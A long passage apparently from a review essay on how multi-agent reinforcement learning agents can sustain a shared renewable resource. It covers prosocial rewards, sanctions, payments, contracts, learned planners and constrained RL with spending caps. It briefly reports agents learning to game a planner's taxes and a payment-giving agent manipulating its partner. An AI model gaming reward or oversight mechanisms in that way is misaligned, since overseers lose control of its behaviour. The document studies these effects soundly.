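An agent that earns 3 points while the others average 1 is at about 18°. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while the others earn something is at 90°. Each agent has a target angle and maximises

own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

This resembles a homeostatic objective that regulates how rewards are divided. Like the equality score, the angle is the same whether all agents are equally rich or equally poor.

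In a version of Harvest with separate patches, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each episode. In some of these populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied:

| Target angle | Total harvest | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 |
| 45° (equal division) | 666 | 0.97 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

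Altruistic agents produced by far the largest harvest but divided it very unevenly. Most of them held back, and a few specialised in eating. They cannot all get the outcome they prefer, because the others receive a high reward only if someone eats the apples. Having fewer active harvesters may have protected the field, much as the beam did in the 2017 experiment, although these agents withdrew because of their own rewards and were not removed by others.

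In one successful mixed population, the stock survived through restraint and spacing rather than fines. Agents with higher target angles were more likely to leave the last apple of a patch, which allowed the patch to regrow. They also kept farther from other agents, so fewer agents harvested the same patch at once.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. This doesn't give an agent a direct stake in anyone else's outcome, but it does give it a reason to pay attention to them. The influence of agent k on agent j is

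D[p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first distribution gives the probability of each action j could take, given k's actual action. The second averages these probabilities over the other actions k could have taken. Agent k adds up its influence on all the other agents and maximises a weighted sum of this total and its ordinary reward.

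For example, suppose k moves half the time and stays still otherwise, and j heads for the orchard 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if k stays still. On average, j heads there 50% of the time. When k moves, its influence on j is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the influence would be zero.

In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there was food outside their view. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar effect in Harvest. Their agents collected more in total than the inequity-averse agents, for which they cite earlier scores of 750 in Harvest and 275 in Cleanup.

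It is less clear how this conserved apples. A signal that food is available could just as easily bring a crowd to a fragile patch. The total harvest shows that the group avoided the worst depletion, but not whether agents spared the last apples or wasted less time searching. The researchers also warn that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. In a version where agents could influence one another only through messages, those that responded to messages more often also tended to earn more, which suggests that the messages were useful to them.

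### Newer methods that balance several aims

Recent work often combines goals that the older methods pursued separately. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, start from an objective with three parts:

own return + λ₁ × group's average return + λ₂ × equality

Equality is the negative of the variance in reward across agents, summed over the steps of an episode with discounting. In the main tests, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 0.1.

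An agent could pursue this objective alone, but Dong and colleagues use a "federation" that agents can choose to join. It learns one policy for the group's total reward and another for equality, and members adjust their own policies towards these. In a second version, without a central body, agents exchange information about their policies within smaller groups. In Harvest and Cleanup, with groups of three and five agents, both versions produced larger harvests than inequity aversion and social influence, and divided the rewards fairly evenly.

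The shared policies may matter more than the weights. Taken literally, λ₁ = 1 in a group of five gives an agent 1.2 points for its own apple and 0.2 for another agent's, or one sixth as much. Willis and colleagues needed a ratio of about 0.4 for all their runs to recover, though they used a different version of Harvest and seven agents. The equality term is also a poor measure of sharing over time. If one of five agents picks an apple and the others don't, the average squared difference is 0.16 regardless of which agent picked it. Agents that take turns perfectly therefore receive the same penalty as a group in which one agent eats everything at the same pace.

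Caftory and colleagues' system, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, removes the need to write a reward formula for each agent. It compares pairs of complete episodes and picks the one that scores better on a group measure such as sustainability, equality or peace. A neural network learns from these choices to predict a reward for each agent's individual actions, and the agents train on the predicted rewards. For example, if episodes in which agents leave isolated apples alone usually score better, the network can learn to give a low reward for eating one.

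Caftory and colleagues report that their agents learned to hold back when apples were scarce, but they tested the method only in Harvest and call it a proof of concept. The method's success also depends on the group measure. For example, a network trained only on the usual sustainability score could reward agents for waiting and then stripping the field. Combining several measures, which the method allows, should make this less likely.

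### One maximiser among restrained agents

All these methods face the objection that a restrained group leaves more for anyone who isn't restrained. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery, suppose three users give everyone's catch the same weight as their own, while a fourth counts only its own. Each of the three wants to leave about 3.6 fish for every fish it takes, and the fourth wants to leave only 0.9. The fourth therefore takes four times as much as each of the others. The long-run results are:

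| Users | Stock | Catch of each restrained user | Catch of each selfish user | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four restrained | 0.475 | 0.062 | – | 0.249 |
| Three restrained, one selfish | 0.341 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.225 |
| Four selfish | 0.184 | – | 0.038 | 0.150 |

The fishery survives in all three cases, and three restrained users still keep the stock well above its level in a selfish group. But the selfish user takes more than half of the catch, and the restrained users each get less than the 0.038 they would get if everyone were selfish. If the three care only about one another, they act like a single user competing with the fourth. The stock is then 0.311 and each of the three gets 0.036, still slightly less than if everyone were selfish. If a designer kept whichever agents earned the most and copied them, restraint would soon disappear.

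Trained agents give similar results. Willis and colleagues combined restrained policies from a group trained with shared rewards with selfish policies from a group trained without them. In Harvest, each additional restrained agent raised the total harvest, but an agent earned more with the selfish policy no matter how many of the others were restrained. In the mixed groups of *SocialJax*, by contrast, an agent earned more by being restrained as long as everyone else was. Neither test rules out a cleverer form of exploitation.

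Hughes and colleagues call inequity-averse agents with the penalty for being ahead "quite exploitable", because nearly the whole group needs that penalty for cooperation to last. Agents with the penalty for being behind are more robust because they can fight back with fines. However, fines work by changing what the other agents learn. A newcomer that no longer learned could keep eating no matter how often it was fined, because the beam in that version doesn't remove it from the game.

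### What happens with unfamiliar partners?

Agents that train together can come to rely on one another's habits. For example, an agent may learn to spare the last apple only because its usual partners do the same. Melting Pot tests for this by placing trained agents with unfamiliar partners. In a simple case of such a test, the mixed groups that Willis and colleagues assembled, restrained agents did not stop a selfish stranger from profiting.

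An agent can protect itself by distrusting every stranger, but *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) points out that agents unable to adapt to new partners may miss opportunities to cooperate. Training with varied partners could help agents both protect themselves and cooperate.

McKee and colleagues found some support for this in 2020. The median agent in their mixed populations earned 27.8 in Harvest, compared with 15.8 in populations where all agents had the same target. They take this as a sign that mixed populations learn more general policies. But the higher median mostly shows that fewer agents were left with nothing, not how these agents would cope with a maximiser from outside their population.

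Dong and colleagues let agents opt out of cooperation from the start. In three resource-allocation games, agents that stayed outside the federation received less reward than its members, so they gained no advantage from free-riding. The researchers did not report this comparison for Harvest, where an outsider can eat what members leave, and they list a measure of the risk of exploitation as future work.

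### One responsible population and many greedy ones

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to give conditions under which restraint can persist in a responsible population that shares a resource with any number of greedy ones. Members of the responsible population choose between low and high consumption, and the choice with the higher payoff spreads. In the greedy populations, high consumption always has the higher payoff, so everyone eventually chooses it.

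Let θ be the rate at which the responsible population restores the resource if all its members consume little, e the rate at which it depletes the resource if they all consume a lot, and E the total extraction rate of the greedy populations. If E is greater than θ, the resource collapses whatever the responsible population does. If E is smaller, its members' incentives decide the outcome. These depend on four payoff differences:

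| Resource | Choice that pays better | Advantage if others consume little | Advantage if others consume a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly gone | Low consumption | p | q |
| Plentiful | High consumption | P | Q |

P, Q and q are positive, but p can be negative, in which case high consumption pays better even when the resource is nearly gone, as long as the others hold back. The resource settles at a level above zero if

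E < θ and −q(θ − E)/(e + E) < p < qP/Q

The lower limit on p rises as the greedy populations take more, so weak incentives that were once sufficient may fail. With a single population, incentives above the upper limit make the resource swing repeatedly between plenty and near-exhaustion.

While the resource survives, the responsible population makes up for what the others take. The share of its members that consume little settles at (e + E)/(e + θ). With e = 0.4 and θ = 1, that share is 29% if there are no greedy populations (E = 0), 64% if E = 0.5, and 86% if E = 0.8.

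Vahmian and Paarporn then let each greedy population's leader choose how much to extract. A leader maximises its own extraction rate multiplied by the level of the resource, so it has some reason to hold back. As the number of greedy populations grows, the resource level, where 1 is fully abundant, approaches p/(p + P) if p is positive and zero otherwise. With P = 2.1, this limit is 0.28 for p = 0.8, 0.09 for p = 0.2 and zero for p = −1. With many greedy populations, the resource therefore lasts only if members of the responsible population benefit from holding back even when the other members already do.

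This result assumes that the leaders avoid any combination of extraction rates that would destroy the resource. Without that assumption, the model also has equilibria in which the resource collapses. If the others together already take more than θ, no single leader can save the resource by taking less, so none has a reason to cut back. The result also assumes that the leaders know exactly what the others extract, which independent learners usually don't.

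### Are stability-seeking agents exposed to the same exploitation?

A maximiser could probably exploit homeostatic agents, but this is an inference from how their rewards work, not an experimental result. The tests of these agents described earlier did not include a maximiser sharing a supply that could run out. The form of exploitation should depend on whether the agents' target applies to their own condition or to the common stock.

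Suppose three agents share the energy reserve with K = 60 and r = 0.917, and each needs 2.75 units a round to keep its private battery at its target. Together they take 8.25, and the reserve settles at about 49 units. The reserve can renew at most 13.75 units a round, which leaves up to 5.5 for a fourth agent. If the fourth agent is a maximiser that takes 5 units a round, the reserve settles at about 36 and everyone's needs are still met. If the maximiser takes 8, the stock falls until, in the twelfth round, only about 2 units remain to meet a demand of 16.25. The homeostatic agents do nothing to prevent this, because their batteries stay at the target until the reserve fails.

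If the three agents instead have to keep the common reserve at 30 units, they will cut their own use to offset the maximiser's. When the maximiser takes 8 units, they have 5.75 left to share, or about 1.9 each instead of the 2.75 they need. When it takes 13.75, they get nothing. The reserve survives, but these agents are even easier to exploit, much like the responsible population in Vahmian and Paarporn's model.

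Agents with private targets have one advantage over restrained agents that take more when the stock grows. Their consumption stays the same, so whatever the maximiser leaves in the reserve remains available to it later. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a stock of 30, taking 5.5 units every round is worth 110 points to the maximiser, while emptying the reserve at once would earn at most 44. A single far-sighted maximiser would therefore have a reason to conserve the reserve, if it could learn how the reserve renews. With two maximisers, each would risk the other taking what it left, which brings back the original problem.

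## Do penalties, payments, contracts and allocation rules protect the resource?

Selfish agents can harvest sustainably if each one loses reward for the harm its harvest does to the others, through a fine, a lost subsidy or a smaller share of what the group produces. In simulations, some of these schemes have brought selfish agents' total reward close to that of agents trained as a team. But the schemes depend on someone who can see what each agent takes, has a reason to act on it and is pursuing the right goal.

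### What overuse should cost

Levhari and Mirman's fishery can show how large a charge needs to be. With four users, α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the joint plan keeps the stock at 0.475, and the users catch 0.249 a round, or about 0.062 each. An extra unit of fish would then add 1/0.062, or about 16 points, to a user's log reward. (A unit here is an entire unfished population, so a real decision would concern a tiny fraction of one.) The extra catch also leaves fewer fish to breed, which reduces the user's later rewards by about 4 points. The user therefore gains about 12 points per unit by exceeding the plan, so the charge needs to be about that large to remove the incentive.

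The same catch costs each of the other three users 4 points as well. A charge of 12 points per unit makes the user pay for their losses and cancels its gain, so keeping to the plan becomes its best choice if the others do the same. At any stock level, the right charge for n users is

charge per unit = (n − 1) / (total catch under the joint plan)

The charge here is 3/0.249, or about 12. If the stock halves, the planned catch also halves and the charge doubles to about 24. Someone therefore has to measure the stock as well as each user's catch.

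Setting the charge too high is about as harmful to the catch as setting it too low:

| Charge, compared with the right level | Steady stock | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.150 |
| Half | 0.309 | 0.213 |
| Right level | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| Double | 0.686 | 0.215 |

The form of the charge also matters. Suppose the authorities instead confiscate half of each user's catch, c. The user's reward becomes log(0.5c), which equals log c minus 0.69. The user loses 0.69 points however much it takes, so the confiscation gives it no reason to take less.

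The authorities can pass each user's charge on to the other three users. If everyone follows the plan, each user then receives as much as it pays. If the authorities instead divide the money among all four, each user gets back a quarter of its own charge, so the charge has to rise to 16 points to have the same effect.

### Agents that learn whom to punish

Agents can also penalise one another. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Agents learn whom to hit in three steps:

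1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, a public record stores what it saw and whether it fired.
2. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation.
3. An agent earns a bonus for hitting someone its classifier expects the group to punish. In the main experiments, it loses twice as much for hitting anyone else.

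The researchers tested this in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and a colour grows faster when it makes up more of the field. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, but everyone benefits if they agree on one colour and share the planting. The other is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, where the agents have to concentrate on cleaning the same type. An agent's own colour shows whether it has recently worked or eaten, which makes free-riders easy to recognise.

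In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better than ordinary learners and earned more on average, even after subtracting the penalties they received. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they hit and when.

The public record helped, but agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's return rose early and then fell. Perhaps the classifiers became worse at recognizing punishable behavior once agents had stopped doing it.

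Groups could also enforce a bad rule. If agents happened to plant many blue berries early and punish those who didn't, the group could settle on blue, which no agent preferred. In Harvest, where the apples are a shared stock, agents might learn to punish anyone who eats the last apple in a patch, but nothing in the method makes them choose that rule. Both games in the experiment test whether agents share necessary work, so the results are only indirect evidence about depletion.

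### Agents that learn to pay others

An agent can also pay others to do something that benefits it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is hard to learn by ordinary trial and error. A payment reduces the giver's score at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually over several episodes, so the giver may never learn that the payment led to the change.

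Their agents, called LIO, therefore learn payments separately from their other actions. Each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that observes what the others do and decides how many points to give each of them. The agents play an episode, update their policies using all the rewards they received, and play again. Each giver then adjusts its incentive function to increase

own reward from the environment in the new episode − α × payments made in the first episode

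where α sets how much the giver minds paying. The giver can calculate how a payment changed the recipient's policy, and how that change affected its own reward.

The Escape Room game shows why payment is useful. In the two-player version, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other loses 1 point by pulling a lever. A selfish agent won't pull the lever unless it is paid. Ordinary learners got negative total rewards, whereas LIO agents came close to the maximum of 9, and close to the maximum of 8 in a three-player version where two agents had to pull the lever. Learners that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

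In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as agents trained by a central learner to maximize their joint reward. Late in training, however, the agent eating the apples also paid for cleaning attempts that missed, probably because its partner no longer missed and it had stopped seeing the difference between successful and failed attempts.

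Yang and colleagues didn't test LIO in Harvest, where an agent would have to reward others for leaving apples alone. That seems harder, because an agent that was never going to eat an apple could still collect the reward. With more agents, each would also prefer that someone else give the rewards, which is the same problem as with gifts.

LIO needs no outside enforcer, but recipients can't refuse payments, which leaves them open to manipulation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, an LIO agent defected while paying an ordinary learner to cooperate. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 when two LIO agents cooperated.

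### Contracts agreed before play

A gift is voluntary, so a selfish agent that has already received the benefit has no reason to pay for it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, remove this problem by letting agents sign binding contracts before they play:

1. One agent proposes a rule that moves points between agents depending on the situation and what they do. It can include a payment on signing.
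2. The others accept or reject the contract, and a single rejection cancels it.
3. If everyone accepts, the agents play as usual and the system makes the agreed payments. They can still choose any action, but they can't avoid paying.

The researchers illustrate this with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. An agent's result is then:

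| Own choice | Other agent's choice | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent does better to defect if there is no contract and to cooperate if there is one. Both agents want to sign because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

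Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result for Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies from every state, so no agent relies on a threat it would do better not to carry out.

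The argument depends on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will sign only if they expect to do at least as well as they would without the contract. The proposer can keep everything above that, so it wants the group's total reward to be as large as possible. So it proposes a contract that makes departing from the group's best policy unprofitable, and collects the gains through the signing payments.

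This guarantees efficiency but not fairness. In the example, the contract raises the total from −4 to −2, and the proposer could demand 1 point for signing. The proposer would finish with 0 and its partner with −2, which is what the partner would have had without a contract. The designer could limit the payments, but this might reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof no longer holds and some equilibria may be worse for the group.

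The contract for Harvest resembles the corrective charge. It fines an agent for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby, and the other agents split the fine equally. The agents choose the size of the fine, from 0 to 10 points. Since an apple is worth 1 point, an agent that eats one in a sparse patch under a fine of 2 has an immediate net loss of 1 point. There is no fine for eating apples in dense patches.

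The agents had trouble learning which contracts to accept while they were still learning to play, so they first trained under random contracts and only then began proposing and accepting them. In Harvest, groups of four and eight trained this way earned more than selfish agents without contracts or with gifts, and at least as much as agents trained jointly. Agents with contracts can outperform jointly trained ones because joint training has to search through every combination of actions and may not find the best one. In groups of two, selfish agents without contracts did best, since there were enough apples for both.

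This is fairly direct evidence that selfish learners can protect a renewable stock. But the researchers knew which apples mattered for regrowth and wrote this into the contract, so the agents only had to agree on the fine.

### Planners that divide the resource

In other systems, a planner decides how much each user receives. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for groups of people who repeatedly received resources from a common pool and decided how much to give back. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used these simulated players to train the planner by reinforcement learning, with the players' total return as its reward.

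With human players, the learned planner produced a larger surplus than rules based on unrestricted welfare or conditional cooperation. The amount it gave out depended on how much the pool held, and it temporarily gave less to people who failed to contribute. Making the reduction temporary may matter because people who receive nothing can't contribute.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) simulates what can happen when a penalty becomes permanent. It places 50 individuals in a network, each at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Contributions grow by 50%, up to a limit, before they are distributed. Individuals tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and they can't contribute if they have too few resources.

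Suppose a pool has five members and four of them put in 1 unit each, which grows to 6 units. If the pool splits the 6 units equally, each member receives 1.2. A contributor ends up with only 0.2 units more than it put in, while the free-rider gains 1.2, so others copy the free-rider. If the pool splits the units in proportion to contributions, each contributor receives 1.5 and the free-rider gets nothing. This rewards contributing, but the free-rider uses up its remaining resources and may never be able to contribute again.

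The simulations followed this pattern:

| How pools pay out | Share who contribute | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | About 0 | Near 0 in most networks |
| In proportion to contributions | About 0.5 | About 0.65 |
| As the learned planner decides | Nearly 1 | About 0.3 |

Equal payment produced low inequality because nearly everyone ended up with nothing. The planner's figures come from runs on a network with a few highly connected members. Each run lasted 200 steps, the same as in training.

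The planner was difficult to train. In eight runs without guidance from simpler rules, it never raised the share of contributors above 90%. When it could imitate three simpler rules early in training, it succeeded in seven of eight runs. Oin and colleagues then tested it for 20,000 steps on four types of new networks. On two of them, its performance declined and inequality rose.

A simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour did better, keeping contributions high on all four types of network. For each pool, it mixes equal payment, proportional payment and keeping resources for the member at the centre, with weights that depend on the pool's wealth and that member's number of neighbours. The rule is also easier to inspect than a neural network, so someone could check it before using it to manage a real resource.

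The individuals in this simulation copied one another according to a fixed formula, but reinforcement learners might find ways to exploit the planner's rule. Caftory and colleagues describe an example from the AI Economist, an earlier project in which a planner learned tax schedules while the agents it taxed were also learning. The planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity, but the agents learned to game the taxes.

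### Replacing the reward with a prediction

Caftory and colleagues' own system, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, goes further than a tax by replacing the points that agents earn for apples with rewards that a neural network predicts. The designer intervenes by choosing the measure of group success.

To compare two episodes, the network adds up its predicted rewards for all actions in each. If the totals are X and Y, it gives the first episode a probability of

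e^X / (e^X + e^Y)

of being the better one. With totals of 12 and 10, for example, this probability is 88%. If the first episode was in fact worse, training lowers the predicted rewards for actions that were common in it and raises those for actions common in the other. Meanwhile, each agent learns from the current predictions using only its own observations.

PPO agents in Harvest recovered from depletion and settled into stable cooperation when they received predicted rewards for efficiency. They never recovered when they earned a point per apple. After training on whole episodes, the network gave a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, although it was not given the rule for how apples regrow.

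A second version, which trained the network on each agent's history separately, also restored the harvest, but its predictions showed no clear difference of this kind. The agents may therefore have reached a good result in another way, so a larger harvest is not reliable evidence that the network has learned how the resource works. Equality also declined in this version when efficiency was the only goal. Both versions maintained high equality when the measure was efficiency multiplied by equality.

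This method requires control over the agents' training, which the other mechanisms mostly don't. A fishing company might accept a charge on its catch, but it probably wouldn't let a regulator rewrite its software's goals. A designer who trains all the agents doesn't face this obstacle and could also use the social preferences described earlier.

### When nobody can see who took what

A charge on each user's catch can't reliably protect a fishery if users can hide what they take. If an inspector records a random half of all catches and keeps the charge at 12 points, the average charge is 6, and the fishery settles at a stock of 0.309 instead of 0.475. Doubling the charge on recorded catches would fix this, but only if users can't choose which catches the inspector records.

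The experiments make it fairly easy to observe what agents do. Agents change colour in the punishment games, and the contract system has data on who ate each apple. Basic LIO agents even have access to one another's policies. A version without this access learned to estimate the policies and still solved the Escape Room game, though more slowly. It still required the other agents' observations and rewards.

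A related requirement of the contract proof is that the system can observe what every agent did, or infer it from what happened next, so that it fines the right one. In a fishery, a falling stock may show that someone took too much without showing who.

One answer is to charge every user for the group's total catch. Each additional unit a user takes still costs it 12 points, so its incentive is unchanged, and the authorities only have to measure the total. But each user now pays about 3 points a round instead of 0.75, and if one ignores the charge, the other three pay for its catch too. The authorities could reduce the burden by refunding a fixed amount each round. Charging for the total would also give learning agents a noisier signal, as a group reward does.

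The problem is often easier in software than at sea, because a program that hands out computing time or stored energy can record every request. It becomes harder again when one owner runs several agents under different names, or when agents can get the resource elsewhere.

### Who has a reason to enforce the rules?

An agent that punishes another loses time and risks retaliation, while everyone benefits if the punishment works. Suppose an agent loses 1 point in missed apples by hitting an overharvester, and this saves 3 points for its group of four, shared equally. The agent gets back only 0.75 points, so if it is selfish it will leave enforcement to others, as it does restraint, even though the group would gain 2 points overall.

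Vinitsky and colleagues solve this with their bonus for punishing in line with the group. In the example, any bonus above 0.25 points would be enough. But agents with this bonus aren't entirely self-interested, and someone has to build it into every agent that is supposed to enforce the rules. An owner who left it out could leave the enforcement to other people's agents.

Contracts and corrective charges rely on the system to enforce them. Enforcement is free in a simulation, but in practice someone has to pay for it. In Levhari and Mirman's fishery model, the right charge would raise the total catch of two users from 0.214 to 0.249, or about 16%. The increase would be about 66% with four users, and with ten the catch would more than triple. Enforcement can therefore be worth a lot in large groups, though monitoring more users also costs more.

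An enforcer that keeps the money from fines gains from overuse, so it may prefer a level of fishing that brings in more fines. Giving the money to the other users avoids this but gives them a reason to accuse one another falsely, which automatic records would help prevent. The communities that Ostrom studied organised their own monitoring, but artificial agents need a designer to give them the tools to do so.

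### A planner with the wrong goal

A planner that sets the charge can cause as much trouble as the users. A planner rewarded for the size of the remaining stock will raise the charge until hardly anyone fishes, while one rewarded for this round's catch will remove the charge and may even subsidise fishing. Both goals might look reasonable in a short test.

Oin and colleagues rewarded their planner only for the average amount of resources that individuals held. They caution that this goal doesn't guarantee low inequality, since the average can be high even when individuals hold very different amounts. The planner distributed resources fairly evenly in their simulation, but it might not in a different environment.

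Using several measures can help. Caftory and colleagues did this and improved equality without reducing efficiency. But they generated all their comparisons from exact formulas, and acknowledge that human judgments would be noisier and less consistent. The designer also has to know in advance which measures matter.

### Charging agents that have targets

A charge can also help when agents' private targets add up to more than the resource can renew. In the harshest of the main energy reserve conditions, each of the four agents needs 2.75 units a round. If each took 2.25 instead, they would use 9 units a round in total, which the reserve could sustain from a stock of 30 if we ignore wear.

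Suppose an agent considers only the current round and loses points equal to the square of its shortage. If it is 0.5 units short and falls another 0.1 units short, it would lose about 0.1 more points, or roughly 1 point per unit. A charge of 1 point per unit taken will therefore make it stop at 2.25 units, 0.5 short of its need. Agents with greater needs would take more and pay more, so the charge would also help direct scarce energy to those that need it most.

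A charge works much less well when the penalty for falling short doesn't get steeper as the shortfall grows. If an agent loses 10 points for every unit it is short, it will take its full 2.75 units at any charge below 10 points per unit and nothing at any charge above that. No charge makes it reliably take 2.25 units, so a designer would have to limit the quantity directly.

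## Can hard limits on resource use replace a better reward?

A limit enforced outside the agents can protect a shared stock even if their rewards still favour taking more. It has to cover the whole group, match what the resource can renew, and leave the agents no way around it. Limits that apply only during training are weaker because they usually cap average use, so a single run can still exceed the cap. Operators of language-model agents rely mostly on spending and call limits, and some expensive incidents in 2026 occurred when these limits were missing or took effect too late.

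### A cap on average use

When a designer sets a charge, the agents' response determines how much they take. Constrained reinforcement learning reverses this. The designer sets the quantity, and training finds the charge. The agent has a reward and a separate cost, which could be the units it takes from a reserve or the number of rounds the reserve spends below half its capacity. The problem is then to

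maximise J(reward) subject to J(cost) ≤ B

where J(reward) is the expected total reward, J(cost) is the expected total cost of an episode, and B is the budget. The usual method combines the two into one quantity, called the Lagrangian:

J(reward) − λ × (J(cost) − B)

The multiplier, λ, acts as a charge per unit of cost. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), which has five agents defend a computer network, updates it after each batch of episodes:

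new λ = max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average measured cost − B))

The charge rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they stay under it, but never below zero. For the four agents whose penalty grows with the square of their shortage, a cap of 9 units a round for the group would bring the charge, λ, to about 1 point per unit, the same as before. The designer doesn't have to know how much the agents value energy.

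The method is less reliable when every unit is worth the same. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per unit, can take up to 260 units in an episode, and has a budget of 200. If it adjusts fully to each new charge, the multiplier never settles:

| Batch | λ during the batch | Units taken per episode | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 260 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 260 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The cycle then repeats. The agent averages about 173 units, which is within the budget, but exceeds the budget in two out of three batches. Real learners adjust gradually, so their swings should be smaller.

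*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) identifies a general weakness of the Lagrangian method. The method ensures that the final policy meets the cap if training converges, but the policies the agent uses during training may exceed it. This may not matter in a simulation, but in a real fishery one of those earlier policies could destroy the stock.

Recent multi-agent systems still exceed their limits. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two agents each control half the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, which incurs a cost when it moves too fast. The limit on average cost was 25. The cost was zero after 100,000 training steps, but it grew as the agents used more of their allowance to earn reward. It exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps before falling back. Two other methods had costs near zero after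 a million steps, but only because their robots hadn't yet learned to move quickly. Low consumption early in training can likewise mean that agents haven't yet learned to consume more, as in the first phase of the apple game.

### Staying within the cap during training

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to keep every policy within the cap while the agent learns. They borrowed an idea from control theory, where engineers prove that a system is stable by finding a quantity that never increases as the system moves. Here that quantity is an allowance, L(s), for the cost the agent may still incur from state s. It must satisfy two conditions:

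L(starting state) ≤ B

expected cost now + expected L(next state) ≤ L(s), in every state

If the second condition holds in every state, the total expected cost is no more than the starting allowance, which is within the budget. The agent can therefore check its policy one state at a time. Each check is simple to compute because the expected cost is a sum weighted by the probabilities of the agent's actions.

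To find the allowance, Chow and colleagues start with a policy that already meets the cap. Suppose this policy takes 8 units a round for 20 rounds, or 160 in total, and the budget is 200. The remaining 40 units allow 2 more a round, so the allowance is 200 with 20 rounds left, 190 with 19 left, and so on. The agent can switch to any policy that takes at most 10 units a round on average, calculate new allowances from that policy, and repeat.

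This guarantee requires the designer to start with a safe policy, and there may not be one for an unfamiliar resource. The agent also has to know the expected costs and how its actions change the state. If a neural network estimates these, the policy can exceed the cap by as much as the estimates are wrong. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the planning algorithms in the 2018 paper apply to models with a finite number of states and actions, and calls the design of Lyapunov functions "non-trivial". The 2019 follow-up says that the original algorithms don't carry over easily to continuous actions, such as drawing any amount between 0 and 5 units.

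An agent's allowance depends on what happens next, which in a group depends on what the other agents do. If they learn new policies after the agent calculates its allowances, the old guarantee may no longer hold.

### One cap for several agents

In the simplest multi-agent version, all the agents share one cost and one budget. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), for example, the cost depends on all the agents' actions together and the budget covers a whole episode, but each agent chooses its actions from its own observations.

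Agents can easily exceed a shared budget even when each agent's change would be safe on its own. Suppose the cap is 9 units a round and four agents take 2 each, leaving 1 unit unused. If each agent learns that there is room for 1 more unit and takes it, the total rises from 8 to 12, though any one of them could have taken the extra unit safely if the other three had not changed. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) makes the more general point that when one learner updates its policy, the range of policies the others can safely use also changes.

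A central learner could coordinate the changes, but the number of action combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible actions, four agents have 625 combinations and ten have almost ten million. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) names this growth as one of two basic challenges. The other is to optimise the group's result while each agent meets its own constraint, such as a limit on how much each device in a wireless network may transmit. The paper also criticises existing decentralised algorithms for assuming that every agent can see the full state.

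A shared cap also does not specify which agents must cut back. The four agents that lose points equal to the square of their shortage need to reduce their combined use from 11 units to 9. If all of them face the same multiplier, each gives up half a unit and loses 0.25 points, for a total of 1 point. If one agent faces a multiplier of 4 and the others face a multiplier of zero, that agent gives up 2 units and loses 4 points. The reserve is equally safe in both cases, but the group loses four times as much in the second.

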